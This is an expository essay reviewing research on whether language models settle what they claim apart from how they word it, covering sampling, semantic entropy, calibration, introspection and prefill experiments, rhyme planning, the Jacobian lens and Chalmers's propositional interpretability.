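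A single run of the network may yield only a fragment of a word, so it is a poor place to look for a choice. Over a whole utterance, later runs can respond to earlier draws. Suppose the train is late and the decoder draws "on" after "The train is". The network can still produce a true sentence by continuing "on its way but running late", but it can also produce "on time", so the unlucky draw leads to a false statement.

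The choice could also lie in the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest policy against a clever opponent is to play each move one third of the time. A player who rolls a die to decide has chosen how to play and can explain why, even though she has not chosen "rock" in particular. Similarly, someone with no preference between "late" and "delayed" could reasonably say "late" five times for every three times she says "delayed". But if she knows that the train is late, it makes no sense for her to say "on time" in a quarter of cases. If she is unsure, she should say "probably late" every time.

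A policy is too general to be a choice, because it exists before any passenger has asked anything. When applied to this passenger's question, it yields particular probabilities that depend on what the network has computed about her train. The whole utterance seems to be the best candidate for a choice, provided that the network gives the decoder only options that serve the same purpose, or makes up for a bad draw in later runs. Whether the utterance qualifies depends on which draws change the proposition, not on whether the decoder draws at all.

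### Words put into a model's mouth

Researchers can test Keshet's claim that models have no perspective from which to endorse or disavow their output by presenting a model with text it did not write as if it were its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which first published the results in October 2025.

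In each trial, the model receives a sentence, such as "The train arrived precisely on schedule", and has to name the word it thinks of. Lindsey fills in the model's answer for it with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread". The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically call it an accident.

A model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by using what it had computed before the word appeared. To separate these possibilities, Lindsey altered the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. He recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added the difference to the activations at the tokens of the original sentence, before the inserted word. This made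 the model more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread". In one example it invented an explanation for why bread had come to mind, then called the explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer disowned the word. Planting the matching concept made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often, but only in a range of layers around the middle of the network. He compared the results with trials with nothing or an unrelated concept planted, so the disturbance alone does not explain the reduction. Planting "bread" after the inserted word, in the user's question, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, showed the largest reductions, and many others showed smaller ones.

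Lindsey suggests that the network compares the word with its own stored predictions. He calls these predictions "intentions" because the decoder samples the assistant's words from them. This is a thin notion of intention, since it requires only that a word agree with an earlier prediction of it and involves no reader or purpose.

Even this reading is open to doubt, because Lindsey changed the activations at the tokens of the sentence. The network may therefore have processed a sentence about a train as though it also had something to do with bread. "Bread" would then have been a sensible answer, and the model could have accepted it without using any record of what it had planned to say. Lindsey checked that models could still repeat the sentence word for word, which shows that the change did not overwrite the text, but a model could do this and still associate the sentence with bread.

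The experiment has other limits. The alteration puts the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and the results may depend on the exact prompt. Lindsey also cannot be sure that the numbers he added represent only bread. He describes the abilities in his study as highly unreliable. In a companion test, he planted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even at the layer and strength that worked best.

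### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders cannot repeat the inserted-word test on Claude, because they have no access to its activations. The nearest thing to a replication is an experiment by G. and Lindsey on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it found the food interesting, but began its reply with "Haggis is". After it finished the reply, they asked it whether somebody else had written the beginning. Across five subjects, including foods, sports and chemical elements, its probability of saying that somebody had ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

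G. and Lindsey then replaced what the network had stored for the user's request with what it stores for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the subjects and to 0.16 for chemical elements. They could also cause the opposite mistake, in which the model had chosen its own topic but reported that somebody else had begun its reply. They did this by replacing the stored request with one for a different topic. This worked in all eight subjects they tried, though not at every point where they made the replacement. Making it after the reply was complete could be enough, so the model apparently works out its answer when somebody asks.

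G. and Lindsey conclude that the network compares its reply with a stored intention. But the numbers they replaced also record what the user asked for. If the new numbers record a request to describe haggis, a reply that begins "Haggis is" fits that request, whatever the network had intended to write. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on internal states, but it doesn't show that those states are intentions.

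The companion test has had mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced it in large open-source models, but found that these models often detect that something is wrong without identifying it, and guess common words like "apple". *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b*, a LessWrong post, reports no success in 400 trials with that model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with a strange prompt and untouched activations. The three open models they tested could not reliably distinguish a strange prompt from altered activations, so the models may only have been detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues also note that people often explain their own behaviour with reasons that had nothing to do with it, so an invented explanation for "bread" does not by itself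 set a model apart from us.

Other studies alter the text instead of the activations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted replies that went against a model's consistent preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of them as not its own, and never said this of replies it had written. Style mismatches mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, while preference mismatches mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Models often returned to it without reporting any tampering. Returning to the usual answer is closer to a speaker correcting a slip than answering a question about authorship is.

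Keshet can reply that recognising one's output differs from endorsing it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can distinguish its own writing from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, sometimes from only a sentence or two. But a cash machine could check whether it had printed a receipt, and nobody would hold it responsible for the amount. Returning to a preferred answer is better evidence of something like ownership, because the model then acts on the difference.

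The inserted-word test also doesn't cover an unlucky draw, the case that matters most for sampling. The model would hardly ever have produced a word like "bread" after a sentence about a punctual train. But when the network gives "late" a probability of 0.47 and "on" 0.24, its stored predictions include both. If the model judges a word by those predictions, it could reject "bread" and still accept "late" on one run and "on time" on the next as what it had meant to say.

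## Whether models separate what is said from how it is worded

Whether a model samples "late" or "on time" changes what its reply claims, while whether it samples "late" or "delayed" changes only the wording. The model's output probabilities don't show which kind of choice is being made, so evidence that it separates content from wording has to come from another source.

### A sum over propositions

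Let x be the conversation so far, u a complete reply and m a proposition. The probability of a reply is then a sum over the propositions it might express:

P(u | x) = Σₘ P(m | x) P(u | m, x)

P(m | x) is the probability that the reply expresses m in any wording, and P(u | m, x) is the probability of the wording u, given that the reply expresses m. Suppose the passenger has asked about her train and the model has only five possible replies. The replies that mean the train is late have a total probability of 0.7, and those that mean it is on time have a total probability of 0.3.

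| Proposition | Reply | P(u given m, x) | P(u given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late (0.7) | The train is late | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Late (0.7) | The train is delayed | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Late (0.7) | It's late | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| On time (0.3) | The train is on time | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| On time (0.3) | It's on time | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Each of these replies expresses only one proposition, so only one term of the sum is above zero. For an ambiguous sentence such as "A bat is stuck in the window", two terms would contribute to its probability.

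Three of the replies begin "The train is", and their combined probability is 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.18 = 0.74. After those words, the probability of "late" is 0.35 / 0.74 = 0.473, that of "delayed" is 0.21 / 0.74 = 0.284, and that of "on" is 0.18 / 0.74 = 0.243. Softmax gave the same three probabilities in the earlier example.

Two hypothetical machines both produce "The train is late" with probability 0.35. The planning machine first draws a proposition, which is "late" with probability 0.7, and then draws a wording for it, which is "The train is late" with probability 0.5. The token machine draws one token after another and never draws a proposition. It opens with "The train is" with probability 0.74 and continues with "late" with probability 0.473.

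A machine that samples one token at a time can give every reply u to a prompt x the same probability, P(u | x), as a machine that first draws a proposition and then words it. Each next-token probability is a fraction. Its denominator is the total probability of all replies that begin with the text so far, and its numerator is the total for those that also continue with that token. When we multiply these fractions along a reply, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves P(u | x). Someone with a million replies from each machine therefore could not tell which one had drawn a proposition first.

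The formula also holds for groupings unrelated to meaning, such as sorting the five replies by whether they contain an apostrophe. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a meaning as a class of equivalent complete sentences, which leaves the meaning of an unfinished sentence like "The train is" undefined. Under this definition, any system that writes sentences has meanings once somebody supplies a rule for which sentences are equivalent. To show that a model separates content from wording, one needs evidence that grouping by proposition matters in a way that grouping by apostrophe does not.

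Grouping words with similar meanings makes the model appear less uncertain. Counting "late" and "delayed" as one option, with a probability of 0.757, lowers the entropy after "The train is" from about 1.06 nats to about 0.55. About half of the original entropy therefore comes from the choice between two near-synonyms.

### Synonyms as rivals

Because probabilities add up to one, a sentence loses probability to its own paraphrases. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied this problem in multiple-choice tests, where researchers often took the option with the highest probability as the model's choice. One question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". But a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option, and "Puddle" can then get a higher probability than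 "Whirlpool bath".

The same thing can happen with the train. A test might list only "It's late", which has a probability of 0.14, and "The train is on time", which has a probability of 0.18. The test would then record "on time" as the model's answer, although the model gives lateness a probability of 0.7.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that a phrase is no longer ranked lower merely because it is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on one science test and from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on a test of common sense, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on an easier science test.

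They also removed the competition between wordings by reversing the questions. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gives "it was 3:30AM" a much lower probability than "it was 3 AM" (log probabilities of about −20 and −16). When either explanation comes first, the log probability of "the bar closed" is about −12. The two explanations therefore have nearly the same effect on what the network predicts next, even though it is far more likely to write one than the other.

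This example is more persuasive than the overall scores. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability scoring for four of the eight model sizes and lowered it for three, including the largest. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that competition from unlisted answers cannot matter when their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers, because no redistribution of that probability could change the result. In the test about the train, the unlisted answers have a total probability of 0.68 and the gap is 0.04, so competition could matter there.

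Surface form competition makes the probability of a sentence a poor measure of how strongly a model favours its claim. It does not show that the model lacks propositions, since it also occurs in the planning machine.

### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the grouping to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on chance differences between runs. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on another.

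Their method samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It judges entailment in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can count as the same answer. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of its members, and the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

For the five replies about the train, the entropy over sentences is about 1.53 nats and the semantic entropy is about 0.61. If the model gave all its probability to the three replies that call the train late, the semantic entropy would be zero, although the wording would still vary.

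Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, a score on which guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, scored 0.790 on average, and ordinary entropy over word sequences scored 0.691. So variation between propositions is a better predictor of whether an answer is right than variation between sentences.

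Mutual entailment does not always match what people mean by "saying the same thing". When a model answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service with "1998" on some runs and "1 October 1998" on others, the method put these answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty. This was strictly correct, because the year does not entail the day, but someone who only wanted the year would have learned the same thing from either answer. Mutual entailment can also group different claims together. "Seven is prime" and "two is even" logically entail each other because neither could be false, but they are different claims.

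### Corrections to the measure

Later work has found errors in how researchers estimate semantic entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced the measure, averaged the negative logarithms of the groups' probabilities, counting each group once. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that this is correct only if the groups are drawn according to their probabilities. In the train example, the average is −½(ln 0.7 + ln 0.3), or about 0.78 nats, instead of 0.61. Farquhar and colleagues' formula avoids the mistake by weighting each group by its probability.

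Ten samples can also miss an unlikely answer. If the model called the train on time in only 5 per cent of its replies, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that all ten samples called it late, and the entropy estimate would then be zero. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the version of semantic entropy that counts answers comes out too low at this sample size. They reduced the error with a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. The method uses the number of groups that appear only once in the sample.

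In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that comparing answers is the weakest part of the method. They gave standard entailment models pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", and the average similarity score was only 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders made the opposite error, scoring contradictory answers at 0.91 because the answers shared a topic and most of their words. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers to a given question, and it improved existing methods in 120 of 126 settings. Their criticism applies less directly to Farquhar and colleagues' main results, for which GPT-3.5 judged entailment and largely agreed with human raters. But in all these studies a separate system decides which answers express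 the same proposition, so a good grouping does not prove that the model under test groups them that way.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that semantic entropy is zero when a model always gives the same wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues had said that their method does not detect such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Models repeat many of these misconceptions consistently, so their answers vary little.

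Post-training makes this consistency more common, at least in some models. In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, the independent researcher Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question from a post-trained model. For 40 per cent of the questions, all ten fell into one group. In Qwen3-14B, this happened for 1.0 per cent of questions before post-training and 28.5 per cent afterwards, but in a different model it happened for only 0.5 per cent after post-training. Liu's main measure groups answers by the word pairs they share, so it cannot distinguish a model that has settled on one claim from one that has settled on one wording.

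Liu attributes the effect to training on pairs of better and worse replies. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that replies already converge once models have learned to imitate example replies, and that suitable prompts reveal the same tendency before any post-training. Its sample replies from several post-trained models read as paraphrases of one another. If that is typical, most of the variation left after post-training is in the wording. A speaker with a definite message would produce the same pattern, but so would a system that had learned several wordings of one stock answer.

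### What calibration requires

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for groups of answers with the same meaning. They sampled many answers to each question and had another language model reduce each to a short form, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both became "Paris". If the most common short answer made up 70 per cent of the samples, they counted the model as 70 per cent confident in it. A calibrated model would be right on about 70 per cent of such questions.

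Models that had only learned to predict the next token did well on this test when they answered in a word or a sentence. The study covered models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Nothing in their training refers to groups of answers, so Nakkiran and colleagues had to explain why the groups' probabilities would be accurate.

Their explanation is that a poorly calibrated model could easily improve its predictions. Suppose that in situations like the passenger's, the model calls trains late with probability 0.7, but only 60 per cent of them are. It would predict text better if it moved 0.1 of its probability from replies that call the train late to replies that call it on time. Since the network outputs only next-token probabilities, it would have to change several of them together. The probability of beginning with "The" would fall from 0.74 to 0.72. After "The train is",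 "late" would fall from 0.473 to 0.417 and "delayed" from 0.284 to 0.250, while "on" would rise from 0.243 to 0.333. The odds of "late" against "delayed" would stay at five to three.

To make such changes, the network must have some estimate of how likely it is to produce an answer of a given kind in any wording. Nakkiran and colleagues say that the model must "know" this (their quotation marks). This is the best evidence from the output data that paraphrase classes correspond to something in the network. It is indirect, because they proved only one of the three steps in their argument and supported the others with weaker proofs and experiments. Having such an estimate is also not the same as having a message to convey, since a forecaster can know that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain without having decided to tell anybody that it will rain.

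Models became poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning and when they reasoned at length before answering. The chatbots people use have usually been through reinforcement learning, so the result does not directly apply to them. However, a model could lose calibration and still distinguish claims from their wording. For example, if training rewards correct answers, a model earns the most reward by giving the most likely answer every time, and its confidence will then exceed its accuracy.

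### Tokens that redirect an answer

The token machine and the planning machine respond differently to interference. In the table, "The train is" begins 80 per cent of the wordings for lateness but only 60 per cent of those for punctuality. The probability of lateness therefore rises from 0.7 to 0.757 after "The train is", and falls to 0.538 after "It's". If an engineer forces the token machine to begin with "It's", it will call the train on time in about 46 per cent of cases. If the planning machine has already drawn "late", the same interference will make it say "It's late", which leaves its claim unchanged.

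In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used this kind of interference on GPT-3.5. They first had the model write an answer by always taking the most probable token. At each position, they then substituted other tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to look for points where the distribution of answers suddenly changed.

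In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most probable until the model wrote "Mia Sara" in its reasoning. After that, nearly all continuations gave Mia Sara as the final answer. This is unsurprising, since a false intermediate step might also mislead a person thinking aloud. A change caused by a token that seems to affect only style is more informative. In a school mathematics problem, the distribution of final answers depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

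Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions for each task. They found at least one sudden change in 63 per cent of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43 per cent of answers to exam questions on many subjects, and none of the answers about coin flips. In most answers, the small probabilities of individual forks also added up, so a sampled answer would have been unlikely to reach the end without a major change of direction.

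They compare this with a person telling a story about somebody who wakes up in a hotel. If the storyteller accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel", she is unlikely to move the story into a hole, but a language model might. The comparison suggests that wording can determine content in GPT-3.5 in a way it normally does not in people. But the study tested only GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and most of the tasks required it to reason in writing before answering. A fork also shows only that the content was still open at that token, and models may settle content earlier in other cases.

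### Rewording the question

If a model separates a question's content from its wording, paraphrasing the question should make little difference to the model's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested this with open-ended survey questions, such as those asking for a person's main news source or the most important problem. Four post-trained models each answered every question 200 times in its original wording, 200 times with changes to spacing and punctuation, and 200 times with one of ten paraphrases drawn at random for each call.

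Changes to spacing and punctuation raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.01 nats, while paraphrases of the same request raised it by 0.98. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entropy of the answers about news sources rose from 1.65 to 3.38 nats. The small effect of spacing and punctuation shows that the models did not react strongly to every change in the tokens.

Paraphrasing a question could make the pooled answers more varied in two ways. Each paraphrase might favour its own answer, or some paraphrases might produce more varied answers than the original wording. Either way, the answers depend on how the question is put. It is less clear that they depend on wording alone, since asking for "the most important problem" is not quite the same as asking what "worries people most". People's answers to surveys also shift with such changes. The study ignored capitals, punctuation and articles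 when it compared answers but did not group them by meaning, so part of the increase may be new wordings of old answers. One of the Llama models gave slightly less varied answers about the most important problem when the question was paraphrased.

Models' answers may be more stable under rewording when the question has a definite answer. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, paraphrased factual questions before sampling answers and detected false answers better than earlier methods did. This would make sense if rewording mainly changes the answers to questions that the model cannot answer reliably. But they also changed how they grouped the answers, so paraphrasing may not account for all of the improvement.

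### States that stay the same across wordings

Looking inside the network should help where output statistics cannot, but in the simplest comparison, contradictory sentences look very similar when they end with the same words. Hoche and colleagues compared a model's internal numbers for pairs such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". The average similarity was 0.87, where 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They attribute this to next-token prediction, which makes the most recent words dominate these numbers.

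Two internal representations can be very similar overall and still differ in a way that a probe can detect. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA with scores between 0.77 and 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy, which is computed from repeated samples. The network evidently contains information about an answer that its repeated samples do not reveal. But many unrelated sentences are correct, so a probe for correctness does not identify which proposition a sentence expresses.

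*Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) proposes comparing sentences by what the model would write after them. "The train is late" and "The train is delayed" would have similar meanings for the model if both made the same continuations likely, such as an apology or a new arrival time. This method can detect that two wordings share a meaning even if no single group of numbers in the network represents it. It does not show whether the similarity comes from one shared internal state or from the network learning each wording's continuations separately.

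The neuron that steered Radford and colleagues' model of Amazon reviews towards praise or complaint functions more like a speaker's message, because it tracked approval across very different wordings. But approval is much less specific than a proposition. "The kettle boils quickly" and "The novel made me cry" can both be favourable, though they say different things. For the passenger's question, a state that functioned as the message would have to represent that the 9.15 in particular is late, and changing it should turn both "late" and "delayed" into "on time" while leaving the rest of the reply alone.

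## Whether models settle content before the words that express it

If some state of the network works as the message behind the reply about the 9.15, it has to exist before the words that depend on it. Next-token training does not require such a state, since it scores the network on one token at a time. But a network can often predict the next word better if it has already computed where the sentence is going, and attention lets it reuse at later tokens what it computed at earlier ones. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the first line limits how the second can end. A poet can write the second line and look for a rhyme only when she reaches the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

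### Writing towards a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model took the most probable token each time and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the network's computation with 30 million "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Some important contributions came from features active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the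 sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for rhyme and meaning at the last word.

The replacement model is only approximate, so the researchers checked this in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model became more likely to end the line with "habit", and words in the middle of the line changed too. The word "like", for example, had depended partly on the "rabbit" features, which favoured a comparison. The same kind of change at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

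They also planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the planted word in 70 per cent of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", Claude normally wrote a line ending in "might". With "green" planted, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", which lost the rhyme but was still a grammatical line that led up to the planted word. In one published example, planting "rabbit" produced a line ending with "a timid hare". This single example is weak evidence that the feature represented the animal as well as the word.

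Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may sometimes have improvised, or the replacement model may have lacked the relevant features. Their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

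### Information that a model does not use

Other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in models whose internal workings are public. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used much simpler techniques that they could apply to many models. They could change the rhyme a model produced or its answer to a question by steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to a network's activations.

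In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, at more than ten model sizes. A simple probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models in all three families. They then tested whether the models used this information through activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Only Gemma-3-27B used it. In its later layers, from about layer 30, the ending came to depend on the line break instead of the first line's rhyme word. Five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, accounted for about 90 per cent of this shift. In every other model, the ending continued to depend on the first line's rhyme word, and patching the line break had almost no effect.

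The two studies need not conflict, because steering can show that a network responds to an added signal, while patching is a better test of what the network normally relies on. Ma and Rui's results also complicate the idea that planning increases with model size, because the information became easier to read in larger models but most of them did not use it.

### Predicting a reply before it starts

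Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked how much of a whole reply one can predict from the network's state at the end of the prompt. They had models write replies with greedy decoding and trained small probes to predict six things:

- how long the reply would be;
- how many steps a mathematical solution would take;
- which of four kinds of animal would appear in a story;
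- which option the model would choose after explaining its choice;
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct;
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim.

The probes did better than chance on all six. They worked on four post-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters. They also worked on the same models before post-training, though less well for length and number of steps. They kept some of their accuracy on prompt datasets they had not been trained on. In a comparison of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were more predictable than smaller ones from the same family, but size did not predict the results across families.

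A probe may predict a reply from the topic and difficulty of the question without finding a plan for the reply. Anyone who reads "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" can guess that the answer will be fairly long, and anyone who knows the answer to a multiple-choice question can guess which option a good model will pick. The story animals are better evidence of a plan because the prompts did not name an animal, although a story set in a park makes a squirrel more likely than a whale. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the states they probed influence the reply. This question matters more now that Ma and Rui have found readable information that most of their models did not use.

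When Dong and colleagues applied their probes at later points in a reply, accuracy fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that a model starts with an overview of the reply, then mainly represents the next few words, and finally represents the outcome more clearly. But they had trained the probes on states at the end of the prompt, so the network might have kept the information in a form that the probes could no longer read. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own replies, even the post-trained models did much worse than the probes.

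With greedy decoding, each prompt had only one reply to predict. With sampling, the same starting state can lead to "delayed" on one run and "on time" on the next. A probe of that state could at best recover the probability of each outcome, and Dong and colleagues suggest training probes to do this. A model can therefore have settled what it will claim before the first word only if nearly all of the probability is on replies that make that claim. Otherwise, sampling settles the claim as the reply is generated. Similarly, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and sampling might have led the line towards either.

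### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for content that a model could put into words but has not yet expressed. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations in the middle of the network affect what the model writes now or later. Let a be the activations at one token in a middle layer, and let h be the final list of numbers, from which the network computes its scores, at that token or a later one. The researchers averaged the effect of small changes in a on h over a thousand prompts:

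J = E[∂h / ∂a]

For any new activations a, they then computed

lens(a) = softmax(W · norm(J a))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W contains the list wᵢ for each token in the vocabulary. The result ranks tokens by how strongly the activations dispose the model, on average, to write them at some point. Averaging over many prompts separates a general disposition to use a word from the activations' effects in one particular context.

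For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the activations, so the researchers could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" without changing anything else. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap like this made the answer that matched the new word the most probable in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

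Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers did, by a median of about 17 per cent, as one would expect if the network first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. This counts against the possibility that the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8".

The method also supports the earlier finding about couplets. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the second line as "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of that line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers swapped it for "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended with "light".

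One swap can also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked for. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the matching answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. A state with these effects resembles part of a message more than a planned rhyme does, because it determines different words in different sentences.

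However, much of a model's writing does not depend on these states. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The same pattern held across eight passages. In another experiment, they suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text or find an answer in it, but it did much worse at two-step questions, summaries, translation and sonnets. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that a model has the relevant content available in this form.

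A concept can also be active in a model without being part of what the model is saying. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting hanging crookedly on a wall. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange", though nothing in the sentence was about oranges.

The lens also gives only a list of words, without showing how they fit together. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", the network might be representing the claim that spiders have eight legs or the question of whether they do. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and think the network may organise its concepts in ways that the lens cannot detect.

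### From a concept to an attitude

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes finding an AI system's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes, and argues that the attitudes matter for understanding what the system does. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers who have identified the proposition still need to know whether the system treats it as true, as a goal, or as a supposition.

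Finding "rabbit" in the network does not show that the network represents the man in the couplet as hungry. The same word could end a line saying that he is as hungry as a rabbit, that he is not, or that a rabbit has taken his carrot. Even if researchers found a representation of the proposition that the man is hungry, they would still have to establish how the network uses it. In a poem, the network presumably does not treat it as a fact about a real man.

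Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, which would mean recording a system's important attitudes as they change. His small example, for a chess program, includes the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain queen move will win (with a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.8), the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others and which mechanisms produced them. No log could list every attitude, because a system that believes one claim arguably also believes every "or" statement that combines it with another claim. Chalmers therefore suggests restricting the log to attitudes that are active or especially important.

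For the reply to the passenger, a useful log might contain:

1. Judgment (credence 0.9): the 9.15 is late.
2. Goal: the passenger learns that the 9.15 is late.
3. Action: write "The train is delayed."

An experiment like the one with the couplet could show that "delayed" was active before the model wrote "The train is", but that would not establish either of the first two entries. Readers could also use the log to see when a sampled word had gone against the model's judgment. If the model wrote "on time" and the log contained only these two attitudes, nothing in the log would explain the claim.

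To fill in such a log, researchers need a way to decide what an internal state represents. Chalmers describes two principles that many theories rely on. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do. Dong and colleagues' probes supply evidence about correlation, and planting "green" in a poem supplies evidence about use. Chalmers notes that theories increasingly appeal to both principles, because correlation works less well for abstract concepts and use often leaves several interpretations open.

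Some methods already get closer to propositions. Meng and colleagues (2022) found activations in the middle layers of a model that helped it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When researchers changed the network there, the model answered "Rome" and even advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But as Chalmers points out, the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". If the edit had made the model believe that the tower is in Rome, one would expect both completions to change.

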